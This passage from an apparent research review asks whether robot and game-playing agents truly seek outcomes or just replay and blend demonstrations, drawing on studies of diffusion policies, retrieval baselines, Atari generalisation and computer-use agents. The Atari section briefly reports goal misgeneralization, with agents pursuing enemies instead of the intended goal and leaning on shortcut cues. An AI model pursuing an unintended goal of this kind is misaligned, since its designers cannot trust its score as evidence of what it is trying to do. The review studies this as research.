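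Kieto proposes a test of this but did not run it. The car would start 1, 2 or 3 m to either side of the lane centre, pointing straight ahead or turned by 15° or 30° in either direction, which gives 30 different starts at each location. The 3 m displacement is 12 times the sideways displacement in the training data, and the 30° turn is 10 times the rotation. A run would count as a recovery if, within 5 seconds and without a collision, the car came within 0.5 m of the lane centre and 5° of the lane's direction and stayed there for 1 second.

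The more informative part of the proposal is to repeat the test on policies trained with no random offsets, with the current small ones, and with full recovery routes. If the car needed the small offsets to return from 2 m, that would be good evidence that it had generalised from small corrections to large ones. If it returned equally well without them, something else would have to explain the recovery, perhaps the lane-centre points that the policy receives as input. Neither result would show whether the car was trying to reach a destination, because the test measures only its return to the lane.

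### Self-correction learned from text

Language models are also imitators, at least at first. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. The resulting base model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of its input. A wrong step in a mathematical solution therefore changes what the model has to continue from, much as a shove changes the position of a robot arm. Recovery here means getting back to a valid solution.

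Published writing contains few corrections because authors usually delete their mistakes. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the effect of leaving corrections in the training data. They used a program to generate school-level word problems with step-by-step solutions, and simplified the arithmetic so that the difficulty lay in the order of the steps. The typical mistake was to start calculating a quantity before finding the numbers it depends on. They trained some models only on correct solutions and others on solutions containing wrong steps that were immediately corrected.

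The models trained on corrections solved more problems than the others, even though they were trained on fewer problems because Ye and colleagues kept the total amount of text the same. This held even when about half of the solution steps in the training text had an error inserted before them. The models still rarely made errors themselves, and they corrected the ones they made.

Noticing a mistake and fixing it were quite different skills in models trained only on correct solutions. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. When the model had just named one that wasn't ready, the classifier detected this about 60% of the time. So the internal state often contained information that something was wrong, but the model continued anyway. Fine-tuning a small number of added weights on corrections didn't significantly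 improve the model's accuracy, but retraining all the weights did, given enough examples.

These models can't have been replaying stored corrections word for word, since the problems have more than 90 trillion possible solution templates. To correct a step, a model has to work out which quantity it can calculate next. But the corrections in the training data don't have to come from anyone who wants the right answer. Ye and colleagues inserted a random later step as a fake error, followed by the proper step as its correction, and found that this crude procedure worked nearly as well as carefully designed mistakes.

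With natural text, researchers can't control the data as precisely, but they can test models before any reward training. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Essential AI (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and checked whether base models could still reach the right answer. The ability appeared early in pretraining and improved steadily. OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), showed some self-correction on all six test tasks. Liu and colleagues and Gandhi and colleagues also found reflective behaviour in base models in 2025. But this behaviour is rare when nobody plants an error. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous self-reflection in about 0.6% of a base model's answers to 500 mathematics problems, far less often than in a model trained on the outputs of reward-trained models.

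Developers had reported that models learn to reconsider their work during reinforcement learning, and the best-known sign of this is the word "wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced that word through the training histories of open models. They examined 18 models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and whose base models almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 models the word stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

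In OLMo-3, a later model in the same family as OLMo-2, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand during a middle stage of training, when its developers added examples of step-by-step reasoning. Reward training then raised it to 12.4 per thousand. Kou and colleagues also gave the model pairs of partial solutions, one correct and one with a planted arithmetic error, and counted words like "wait" in the next two sentences. After reward training, these words distinguished the flawed solutions from the correct ones better, but they also appeared more often after correct ones.

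A model can write "wait" without correcting a mistake, or correct one without announcing it. In most of these models, the word came from the training data, so it isn't by itself a sign that the model cares about getting the answer right.

### Could an imitator learn the demonstrator's goal?

A serious objection to treating all of this as mere copying is that the people in the demonstrations were pursuing results. Suppose the demonstrations show someone carrying cups to hundreds of different shelves, from many positions and after many kinds of accidents. A network could store a separate reaction for each case, but it might fit the data more easily by representing which shelf the cup is going to and working out the movement from that. If so, copying a goal-seeking demonstrator across enough situations would produce an imitator that is also outcome-seeking, and its recoveries would be good evidence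 of that.

The objection is plausible for systems trained on very varied data, such as large language models. Ye and colleagues' models learned to track which quantities were ready to calculate although nobody trained them to report it, so imitation can produce useful internal variables that the data never state. The objection is less convincing for an arm that has learned to seat one disk in one groove. If the result never changes, representing it separately from the movements that produce it has little benefit for the network.

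Ge and colleagues' 0 out of 80 doesn't settle the matter in the other direction either, because a model can encode that it has made a mistake without being able to fix it. An arm might similarly encode where the disk belongs without having learned how to continue from a failed attempt.

Better evidence would come from demonstrating recoveries for some outcomes but not others. Suppose an imitator trains on clean runs and recoveries for shelf A, but only on clean runs for shelf B. An experimenter then shoves it on the way to B. It should swing back towards A or get lost if it has only learned reactions to shoves, but continue to B if it represents its destination and can plan a route there. Repeating the test with more shelves in the training data, but the same total number of demonstrations, would show whether the variety of shelves makes the difference.

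The experimenter would have to tell the robot at the start which shelf to use, rather than indicate the shelf with a marker that stays in view. Otherwise, a rule that only reduces the distance to the marker, like the car's rule for the lane centre, would also pass the test.

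## Replaying and blending demonstrated actions

Imitators sometimes recover in ways that no demonstrator showed them. In a well-known case from *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm on 136 demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block into a target area on a table and then moving the arm's tip to a separate end zone. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 test runs.

In a separate run, the experimenters interfered three times. They waved a hand in front of one camera for three seconds, and the arm jittered but stayed on course. They shifted the block while the robot was making fine adjustments, and the robot began pushing from the opposite side. Then they moved the block after the robot had finished pushing and was heading for the end zone. The robot turned back, pushed the block into place again and went on to the end zone. Chi and colleagues say that nobody had demonstrated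 this behaviour, and suggest that the policy may be able to "synthesize novel behavior" in response to unseen observations.

Demonstrations that contain no such recovery may still contain all its pieces. The robot can't have copied the recovery whole, but it could have combined copied pieces, so copying remains the main alternative to outcome-seeking.

### How old pieces make a new sequence

A diffusion policy produces actions by removing noise. During training, the software adds random noise to a short sequence of demonstrated actions and trains a network to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the latest camera images. To act, the policy starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, subtracts part of it, and repeats these last two steps until a clean sequence of actions is left. In the block task, 16 rounds produced the arm's next 16 positions.

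The robot carried out only the first six positions, which took 0.6 seconds, before the policy took in new images and started again from fresh noise. The policy received the two latest frames from each camera, so it had no record of what the robot had been doing a few seconds earlier.

In the third disturbance, the experimenters moved the block after the robot had finished pushing it. The images then showed a block out of place, as they did at the start of every demonstration, because the operator began each one by tossing or pushing the block onto the table at random. The demonstrated response was to push it. When the block was back in the target, the images resembled the end of a demonstration, where the operator moved to the end zone. The robot could therefore produce a sequence nobody had demonstrated by joining two steps that appeared in every demonstration. The policy's lack of memory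 probably helped, since its input included no record that the robot had already finished pushing.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. An arm halfway to the end zone with the block out of place may not have looked much like any demonstration, and Chi and colleagues did not measure how similar the images were to those in the demonstrations. They also describe only one episode, so we don't know how often the robot would have turned back.

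Their other tasks fit the same explanation fairly well. A robot that had learned to turn mugs over sometimes picked up a mug it had dropped, although no demonstration included this. The dropped mug was lying on the table, as it had been at the start of the run. A pair of arms that had learned to unroll a mat often got stuck repeating their first grasp after missing it. A missed grasp leaves the scene almost unchanged, so the policy would tend to produce the same action again. Some shirt-folding runs failed because the robot kept adjusting the shirt at the end, which is hard to reconcile with acting to get a folded shirt.

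### A lookup table for actions

A policy that joins pieces of demonstrations needs some way to choose each piece. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a diffusion policy trained on a small dataset works much like a lookup table from images to actions, which would effectively make it a retrieval policy.

To test this, they trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations. Each demonstration had the cup in a different place on an even grid, except for a square in the middle that they left empty. They then tried four kinds of unfamiliar input:

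- They put the cup between demonstrated positions.
- They slowly moved it through the empty square from one demonstrated position to another.
- They moved it gradually out of the fixed camera's view.
- They left the cup in a demonstrated position but added objects such as a hammer, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

He and colleagues measured replay with a similarity score:

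S = 1 − d(run, nearest) / d(nearest, second nearest)

Here d is the average distance between matching points on two movement paths, "nearest" is the demonstration closest to the robot's run, and "second nearest" is the next closest. Suppose the two closest demonstrations are 4 cm apart on average. The score is 1 if the run lies exactly on one of them and 0.5 if it passes halfway between them, 2 cm from each.

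When the cup was in a demonstrated position, the scores were close to 1, as expected. Surprisingly, the policy also replayed a training sequence almost exactly in all four unfamiliar conditions. When the cup was between demonstrated positions, where an averaging policy should score about 0.5, the path closely matched one of the neighbouring demonstrations. When a picture of a cat or dog replaced the camera image, the arm still made one of the demonstrated reaches. Unfamiliar images tended to produce the same one or two sequences.

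The score measures how closely a run repeats a demonstration, whether or not the robot gets the cup. This is useful because a replayed reach will pick up a cup that is close enough to a demonstrated position, and the run will look like a successful adjustment to a new position. If the cup is further away, the same reach will miss.

He et al. also built an explicit lookup table. A small network turns each camera image into a short list of numbers, and the system finds the closest stored list and repeats the actions that followed it. On a real robot, with the cup in positions used in the demonstrations, both the table and the diffusion policy succeeded every time. The table took about 0.009 seconds to choose its actions, and the diffusion policy took about 2.65 seconds. A cruder table that compared raw pixels also retrieved the right demonstration every time, but completed the task in only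 63% of runs.

The equal success rates show that a lookup table is good enough for this task, but not that the diffusion policy is itself a lookup table. The similarity scores are better evidence for that, though they come from one task and 30 demonstrations.

### Why small datasets lead to replay

Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* that if a diffusion policy minimises its training loss exactly, then for any observation in the data it outputs only the actions stored with that observation. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so each observation usually has just one stored sequence, which the policy would replay. A large enough network trained for long enough will approach this solution.

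The theorem doesn't cover new observations, and real networks don't reach the exact minimum, so the amount of data matters. Chew Chia and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which each observation and each action is a list of 16 numbers. Only the first number of the action has to be right, and the other 15 are random. A policy that had learned the task would generate new random values for those 15, so an output that matches a stored action on all 16 numbers must be a copy. With 1,000 examples, most of the policy's outputs were near-copies of stored actions. With 100,000 examples, almost none were, and the policy matched the demonstrator's range of valid actions much better.

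He et al. saw the same change when they trained a network with 9.5 million parameters to draw points on a star-shaped outline. With 20 examples, the network reproduced them, and with 100,000 it filled in the whole outline. With small datasets of other shapes, it sometimes interpolated between examples that were close together. One network can therefore both replay and generalise, depending on how dense the data are locally.

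Training time also matters. *PAC-DP* (2026) cites work showing that image generators generalise for a long period before they start to memorise, and notes that researchers understand this much less well for diffusion policies. He and colleagues stopped training their policy when its error on held-out demonstrations was lowest. At that point it couldn't accurately reproduce even the training actions, so for this robot, at least, stopping early did not produce a useful policy that avoided memorisation.

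Chew Chia and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies in robotics typically operate in or near the range where they memorise. Their conclusion relies partly on He and colleagues' results, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

### Tasks that a lookup table cannot do

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (*Much Ado About Noising*, 2025) accept that lookup might explain success on fairly simple tasks such as Can, in which a simulated robot moves a drink can to a bin. But they argue that it cannot explain success on Tool-Hang, in which the robot must fit a hook into a stand and hang a tool on it.

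Pan and colleagues' evidence is a nearest-neighbour policy that finds the five training states most similar to the current one and averages their stored actions, weighting closer states more. On Tool-Hang, it never succeeded when it output one action at a time. It succeeded 4% of the time with sequences of 8 actions, 12% with 16 and 2% with 32. Pan and colleagues also trained flow policies, which, like the closely related diffusion policies, turn noise into actions in several steps. Their average success rates on the same task ranged from 54% to 75%, depending on the network's design. Ordinary regression policies, which output an action in a single step, averaged between 36% and 64%.

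Tool-Hang has only 200 demonstrations, so a small dataset doesn't guarantee that lookup will explain a policy's success. But Pan and colleagues give no nearest-neighbour result for Can, so their contrast between the two tasks is partly conjecture. Their policy also averages the actions of five neighbours, whereas He and colleagues' table repeats the action of one. The 12% result is therefore evidence against only one way of averaging stored actions, using one measure of similarity between states. A better measure might find more useful neighbours.

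### Staying close to demonstrated actions

Pan and colleagues studied why flow policies beat regression policies on precise tasks. They found that error on held-out demonstrations (the validation loss) was a poor guide to success, so more accurate copying of the demonstrator may not explain the advantage. For one network design, a flow policy's success rate rose from 36% to 58% when it refined its action in nine steps instead of one, although its validation loss stayed at 0.053. For another, success rose from 6% to 68% while the loss barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089.

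One reason is that validation loss measures errors only in states the demonstrator visited, not in those a drifting robot reaches. Another possible reason is that it counts errors of equal size equally, even though their effects can be very different. A hook that is 2 mm to one side of its hole won't go in, but one that is 2 mm behind schedule on the correct path will go in slightly later.

Pan and colleagues therefore measured what they call manifold adherence. The manifold is the set of plausible actions in a given situation, which is much smaller than the set of all movements the arm could make. To approximate it, they first nudged a demonstrator's action at random, so that the robot ended up in a slightly unfamiliar state. They then found the nearest training states and collected the actions stored with them as the columns of a matrix A. The error of the policy's action a is

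‖a − P_A(a)‖ = min over c of ‖a − Ac‖

where P_A(a) is the closest point to a that any weighted combination of the neighbours' actions can reach, and c is the list of weights. Suppose that an action consists of a sideways, a forward and an upward movement, and that the two neighbours' actions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The equal blend (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an error of 0. Adding an upward movement of 0.2 makes the error 0.2, because neither neighbour moved upwards.

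On one version of the Tool-Hang data, this error averaged 0.042 for flow policies, which succeeded 72% of the time, and 0.067 for regression policies, which succeeded 64% of the time. The validation losses on this version were not equal, but which kind of policy was more accurate depended on which of two calculations was used. In the block-pushing task, extra refinement steps gave paths that went around the side of the T instead of straight into it.

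An exact replay also has an error of 0, since (1, 0, 0) is a combination of the neighbours with weights 1 and 0. Because the weights can be any numbers, (3, −2, 0) has an error of 0 too, although it resembles neither neighbour. Pan and colleagues' measure, manifold adherence, therefore doesn't distinguish replay from blending, and a policy that is a lookup table could do very well on it. He and colleagues' similarity score does distinguish them, since the replay scores 1 and the equal blend scores 0.5.

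The measure also provides no evidence about outcomes, since a policy can often get back on track without any information about the result, by outputting something like what demonstrators did in nearby states. Pan and colleagues say they don't know what mechanism makes flow policies adhere better, and they treat the link between adherence and success as a conjecture with preliminary evidence.

### Large robot models

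Many newer robots run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually train these models on large collections of robot data, then fine-tune them on demonstrations of particular tasks. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) tests how well plain retrieval does on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks on which many of these models now score above 95%.

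Grachev and colleagues use a retrieval policy that is not trained to act. It compares the current images, instruction and robot position with about 137,000 stored moments from 1,693 demonstrations, picks the 13 closest, with at most one from any demonstration, and averages the actions that followed. They also ran it on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the same tasks, for instance by moving the camera, the objects or the robot's starting position.

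| Policy | Success on LIBERO | Success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, 13 neighbours blended | 91.7% | 82.4% |
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% |
| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% |

The retrieval policy's success rate fell by fewer points on the altered tasks than that of any of the nine large models tested, and only two of the nine had a higher success rate on those tasks. On this benchmark, handling altered conditions is therefore weak evidence of outcome-seeking, since a policy that only averages stored movements does it better than most of the trained models.

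When Grachev and colleagues cut the number of neighbours to one, success on the standard tasks fell from 91.7% to 78.6%. Even this version isn't quite pure replay, because it combines the predictions from successive lookups. Any number of neighbours between 4 and 32 gave about 90% success. Blending neighbours thus adds roughly 13 percentage points to near-replay, still without any representation of the outcome.

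The results also suggest some caution about Pan and colleagues' 12%. When the retrieval policy compared raw pixels instead of features from a standard image-recognition network, its success rate fell to 57.2%. Retrieval's success depends heavily on the similarity measure, so a low score with one measure doesn't rule out retrieval with another.

None of this shows that the large models themselves retrieve. Grachev and colleagues looked for signs of retrieval by comparing the models' actions with a blend of the eight nearest stored movements. The blend accounted for 63% to 93% of the variation in the models' actions, compared with 78% for human demonstrations kept out of the memory. Five of the eight models compared acted more like the blend than the humans did. Good imitators of the same demonstrators should produce similar actions whatever their mechanism, so this is consistent with retrieval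 but doesn't establish it. The models may also be doing something other than retrieval, since the blend doesn't account for all the variation. On the suite of longer tasks, π0.5 succeeded 96.2% of the time and blended retrieval 81.4%, a much larger gap than on the other suites.

The near-exact replay that He and colleagues describe for small datasets probably doesn't carry over in full to larger ones, since one neighbour does so much worse than several and the models' actions differ noticeably from stored ones. Their more general point, that much apparent skill needs little beyond the demonstrations, holds up surprisingly well on LIBERO. But LIBERO is a weaker test of large datasets than the size of the models suggests. Its 1,693 demonstrations cover 40 tasks, or about 42 per task, which is close to He and colleagues' 30. A much better test would be a model working in kitchens it has never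 seen, after training on thousands of others, and the LIBERO results are little evidence of how such a model would behave.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) give some evidence in *Back to the Familiar Future* that recovery in a large model still depends on the situation being familiar. They used a model that generates an image of the near future and then chooses actions to match it. It completed 91.3% of standard LIBERO tasks, but only 56.3% when the experimenters shifted the gripper, moved an object or laid one on its side partway through.

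Shin and colleagues then had the model generate a series of future images before each run, while everything was still in order. After the disturbance, a separate selector chose one of these images and held it fixed as the model's target. Success rose to 74.0% with no change to the model's weights. (This version was told when the disturbance happened. With a detector that had to work out the timing, success was 64.4%.)

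So the model could often carry out the necessary movements, but it did so less reliably when it had to generate an image of the next step from a disturbed scene. This future image is fairly close to an outcome representation, since it represents an intermediate result and changing it changes the actions. However, the selector had learned from trial runs which images lead to success, so these recoveries were partly due to a component outside the model. Shin and colleagues also chose only among images of the same task, so it is unclear whether an image of a different result would have led the robot to produce that result.

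### What is left after ruling out replay

An agent may blend demonstrated actions instead of replaying them or seeking an outcome, so evidence against replay is not necessarily evidence for outcome-seeking, or vice versa. Suppose demonstrators grasped a cup at 10 cm and at 20 cm from the edge of a table, and an experimenter puts it at 15 cm, too far from either position for a replayed grasp to work. An outcome-seeking arm would reach to 15 cm, but so would an arm that averages the two demonstrated reaches.

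Leaving blending out of the denominator of the likelihood ratio overstates the evidence for outcome-seeking. Suppose an observer starts with a 50% chance that the arm is outcome-seeking, 25% that it replays and 25% that it blends. Suppose also that the chances of a successful grasp at 15 cm are 90%, 0% and 80% respectively. One success eliminates replay and raises the probability of outcome-seeking to 0.45 / 0.65, or about 69%. An observer who had never considered blending would have raised it to 100%. A second success raises the probability only to about 72%, because outcome-seeking and blending predict nearly the same success rate, so further tests of the same kind help very little.

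If half of the demonstrators went left around a bottle and half went right, averaging their paths would send the arm into the bottle. An arm that goes round it is therefore doing something other than simple averaging, but it isn't necessarily seeking an outcome. Replaying one demonstration would also take the arm round. So would a blend that gives less weight to neighbours that disagree with the dominant movement, as Grachev and colleagues' retrieval policy does. Changing the written instruction has a similar weakness if demonstrations exist for the new one, since a retrieval policy can look those up.

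Chi and colleagues argue, by contrast, that to predict several of a demonstrator's future actions, a policy must implicitly learn how the system will respond to the earlier ones. For the drifting car that halves its offset x at each step, the next three corrections are −0.5x, −0.25x and −0.125x. They shrink only because each correction reduces the offset, so a network that predicts all three has in some sense learned how steering affects the car's position.

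That is a small step towards representing outcomes. The network could store the three multipliers as constants fitted to the demonstrations, without comparing where different corrections would lead. A network may need to know the consequences of actions to predict what a demonstrator will do next, but it is outcome-seeking only if those consequences determine which action it chooses.

The block-pushing test has the same limitation. The experimenters moved the block and obstructed a camera, but the target stayed where it had been in all 136 demonstrations. A policy that had learned to push the block to that spot on the table, without using the target's outline, could have turned back in the same way.

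## Task-trained agents in unfamiliar states

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that an agent will cope with unfamiliar states, because the return doesn't depend on states the agent never visits. People still tend to expect more of a reward-trained agent than of an imitator, because reinforcement learning selects policies for their results. They expect the agent to find another way to the result in a new situation, at least if the rules and controls are the same. Trained agents might do so even without a guarantee, and researchers have mostly tested this with video games, where scoring is automatic and an experimenter can change one thing at a time.

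Most of these experiments start the agent in an altered situation instead of disturbing it during a run. Recovery means reaching the result from there, which in a game usually means getting a good score.

### Standing still in a familiar maze

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the situations in a game into three groups:

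- On-policy states are those that the trained agent reaches by itself from the usual start.
- Off-policy states are those that some other way of playing could reach from the usual start, but that this agent doesn't reach.
- Unreachable states are possible under the game's rules, but no way of playing leads to them from the usual start.

Agents explore at random during training, so an agent may have learned what to do in off-policy states that it no longer visits. An agent that tried every move in every reachable state and kept the best moves in a table could handle any of those states, including off-policy ones, without generalising, much like a retrieval policy. It would have no entry for an unreachable state. An experimenter can therefore use unreachable states to rule out memory of the exact situation, though not of very similar ones, even without a record of the training.

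Witty and colleagues used Amidar, an Atari game somewhat like Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and scores the first time it crosses each line segment. Touching any of five enemies ends the game. The agent was a deep Q-network, which takes the last four frames as input, estimates how much reward would follow each possible move, and makes the move with the highest estimate. Amidar always starts the same way, so the team wrote a close copy, Intervenidar, in which they could move the player and the enemies and alter any of the 88 line segments.

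They produced off-policy states in three ways. The agent took over a game from a human player, took over from a differently trained agent, or played normally and then made 10 or 20 random moves. For unreachable states, they changed the board in one of five ways before play began. They also trained a separate benchmark agent on each kind of altered board, to see how hard the altered game was.

| Change to the board | Benchmark agent's reward, as a share of the ordinary agent's reward in the ordinary game |
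|---|---|
| One line segment added | 94% |
| One enemy moved up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |
| One to four segments already filled in | 77% |
| Player starts somewhere else | 90% |

The ordinary agent did worst when a few segments were already filled in or the player started in a different place. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had crossed a single segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though this put the level slightly closer to completion.

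Difficulty explains little of this, since a benchmark agent trained with varied starting points earned 90% of the ordinary reward. The exception is removing enemies, where even the agent trained for that change reached only 14%, although the game should be easier without them. A low score there is therefore weak evidence that the ordinary agent failed to adapt.

The network's reward estimates help explain why the agent stood still. In the ordinary game, they were close to the reward the agent went on to earn, with small errors in both directions. In off-policy and unreachable states, they were always too high, and the agent did much worse than predicted. The states where it did worst were also the furthest from its training states, as measured by activity in the network's last layer. The network apparently didn't represent them as small variations on the same game.

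A Q-network chooses moves by predicting their results, so in a literal sense it satisfies half of the definition of outcome-seeking. The other half is that the actions change when the way to the result changes. This network had learned a value for each move in each kind of picture. It had no separate procedure for finding the nearest unfilled segment and working out a route, so nothing else in the agent could correct those values when they were wrong.

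Witty and colleagues also tried to train agents that handle unfamiliar states better. Longer training raised the reward in the ordinary game but slightly lowered it in altered ones. Some smaller networks did a little better than the full-sized one. The largest improvement came from starting each training game with 50 random moves, which nearly doubled the reward both on altered boards and when the agent took over from a human player. With one enemy moved, the agent's reward came close to that of the benchmark agent trained for that change.

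The random moves only widened the range of states the agent trained on. They gave it no new information about the purpose of the game, and the reward stayed the same. Two agents trained on the same reward can therefore differ greatly in how well they recover, just as two imitators of the same demonstrator's goal can.

### Easier games, lower scores

Amidar is only one game, and it contains no randomness, which makes it unusually easy to memorise. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran a broader test with 17 Atari games and about 30 altered versions, which they made by overwriting values in memory as the games ran. Most of the changes made the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the cars stopped moving, and in Kangaroo, where a mother climbs to her joey, the monkeys and falling coconuts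 disappeared.

Easier versions are useful because a drop in performance on a harder game might show only that the game is harder. During training, the game also had a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action, so a memorised sequence of moves would not have worked.

Every type of agent scored lower on the altered games, including several that learn from pixels and several that receive a list of the objects on the screen. IMPALA, a pixel-based agent with a more complex network than the others, still scored above expert human level on average. That average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so IMPALA may still have scored very poorly in some games.

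For comparison, about 130 people each spent 10 to 15 minutes learning one of 15 games, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Their scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist, and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA's score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents did worse.

The contrast is real but probably exaggerated. Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 versions partly because most agents did badly on them, so 10 out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often agents fail when a game gets easier. The people also had more practice by the time they reached the altered version and could keep learning as they played it, whereas the agents had finished training.

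*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study from the same group, also trained agents directly on the altered games, a control that the larger comparison lacks. All the agents used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and the human scores come from at least three people per game.

| Altered game | Agent trained and tested on the original | Agent trained on the original, tested on the altered game | Agent trained and tested on the altered game | People, original and altered |
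|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 and −12.2 |
| Boxing with one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 and −12.8 |
| Freeway, all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 and 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 and 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 and 12,200 |

In Pong, Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man, agents trained on the altered game did about as well on it as ordinary agents did on the original. PPO could therefore learn these versions, but the ordinary agents' skill didn't carry over to them.

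Kangaroo is different, because even an agent trained on the altered game scored nothing. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the ordinary agents had never received a reward for reaching the end of the level. Blüml and colleagues note that agents in this game prioritize fighting enemies over rescuing the joey. Removing the monkeys they fight may therefore have removed the only thing such agents had learned to pursue. When an agent learns a goal its designers didn't intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralization, we can't tell from its score whether it is failing at its own goal or only at the intended one.

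Human scores are an important check on how to interpret the agents' failures, because people can score badly while still wanting to win. In altered Pong, the agent's score fell to −12.6, about level with the people's −12.2. In one-armed Boxing, the agent scored well above them. In Freeway, the ordinary agent lost about a third of its score but still got the chicken across nearly as often as people did in the original game. An agent's score can therefore drop by a large percentage while the agent keeps reaching the result.

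Blüml and colleagues trace the failure in Pong to a shortcut. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so agents learn to judge the ball's height from the paddle, and they misjudge it when the paddle stops. They call this a misaligned policy, which seems too quick, because an agent can rely on a bad cue for the ball's position and still be trying to return it. A tennis player who reads serves from the server's shoulder would also start missing if the server kept the shoulder still. The agent may have been trying to return the ball with poor information, or it may have learned a set of reactions to the opponent's paddle, and either would explain the misses.

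### An agent that picks up what it dropped

Some agents trained by reinforcement learning recover quite well. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave simulated robot arms a single example of the finished state, such as a peg in its hole, with no demonstrations or reward signal. Random movement never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each of the three arm tasks. The trained agents first succeeded after an average of about 3,200 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,300 at moving a block between bins and 15,900 at inserting the peg.

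The training method is called contrastive reinforcement learning, and it repeats three steps:

1. The agent tries to reach the goal, and the software stores the whole run.
2. A network learns to recognise which later states follow from which actions. It sees a state, an action and a possible later state, and training raises its output if the later state came from the same run and lowers it if it came from another.
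3. The policy trains to choose actions for which this output is high when the later state is the goal.

The network's output is the product of two lists of numbers, one for the current state s and action a, and one for the goal g. At the end of training it should satisfy

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = log Q(s, a, g) − log ρ(g)

where Q(s, a, g) is how likely the agent is to reach g after taking action a, with later arrivals counting less, and ρ(g) is how common g is in the stored runs overall. The last term is the same for every action, so the action with the highest output is the one most likely to lead to the goal. Failed runs are useful too. A run that ends with the peg on the table still contains information about how pegs get onto tables.

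Later in training, an arm that dropped the peg would pick it up again and continue. Liu and colleagues also moved the peg or the lid by up to 5 cm along each axis, at the start of a run or partway through. The agents coped well with changes at the start and moderately well with those partway through. In three of the four tests, they did better than agents that had practised on a range of easier and harder goals.

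Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents recovered because they had explored widely. Early in training, the arms flipped the lid over, pushed the block far away and knocked the peg against the box, so displaced objects were probably familiar to the agents. The same explanation fits Witty and colleagues' random starting moves, but Liu and colleagues' experiments did not test it separately.

Alternatively, these agents may recover because the method itself makes them outcome-seeking. They choose actions by how likely they are to lead to a stated goal, and they represent that goal in a separate internal variable, ψ(g), so they come much closer to having an outcome representation than the Amidar agent does. But the agents had both wide coverage and this way of choosing actions, so we can't tell from their recoveries which was responsible. The tests also used the same goal the agents had pursued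 throughout training, so a policy could have become a set of fixed reactions suited to that goal, despite the way it was trained.

A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues is more suggestive of outcome-seeking. They gave an agent in a maze a goal it could not reach, and its paths seemed to head for that goal until it got stuck. The agent had no successful run to repeat, so its direction must have come from something else. However, the researchers judged this by looking at the paths, and an agent that reduces its distance to a point would produce similar ones.

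### Restoring a screen or finishing the task

Among more recent systems, the computer-use agents that Bang and colleagues tested seem to have failed most dramatically, since EvoCUA-32B almost never restored the earlier state after an injected error. The scores are reasonable measurements of restoration, but Bang and colleagues' method limits what the scores can show about outcome-seeking.

Bang and colleagues used only runs that succeeded in all three replays, so that chance events on the desktop would not distort the comparison. After the injected error, the agent could take up to a fixed number of steps. The software then checked only the final state, in which the screen had to match the earlier one with a similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical.

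An agent can therefore fail by finishing the task along a new route, or by restoring the earlier screen and then continuing the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a title bold, and the injected error opens a web browser over the document. The agent closes the browser, which restores the earlier screen, and then clicks "Bold". It passes if it is limited to one step but fails if it is allowed ten, because by the end the title is bold and the screen no longer matches the earlier one.

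Bang and colleagues' results fit this pattern for three of the five agents. The table shows how often each agent restored the earlier state on OSWorld without being asked.

| Agent | At most 2 steps | At most 4 steps | At most 5 steps | At most 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
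| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

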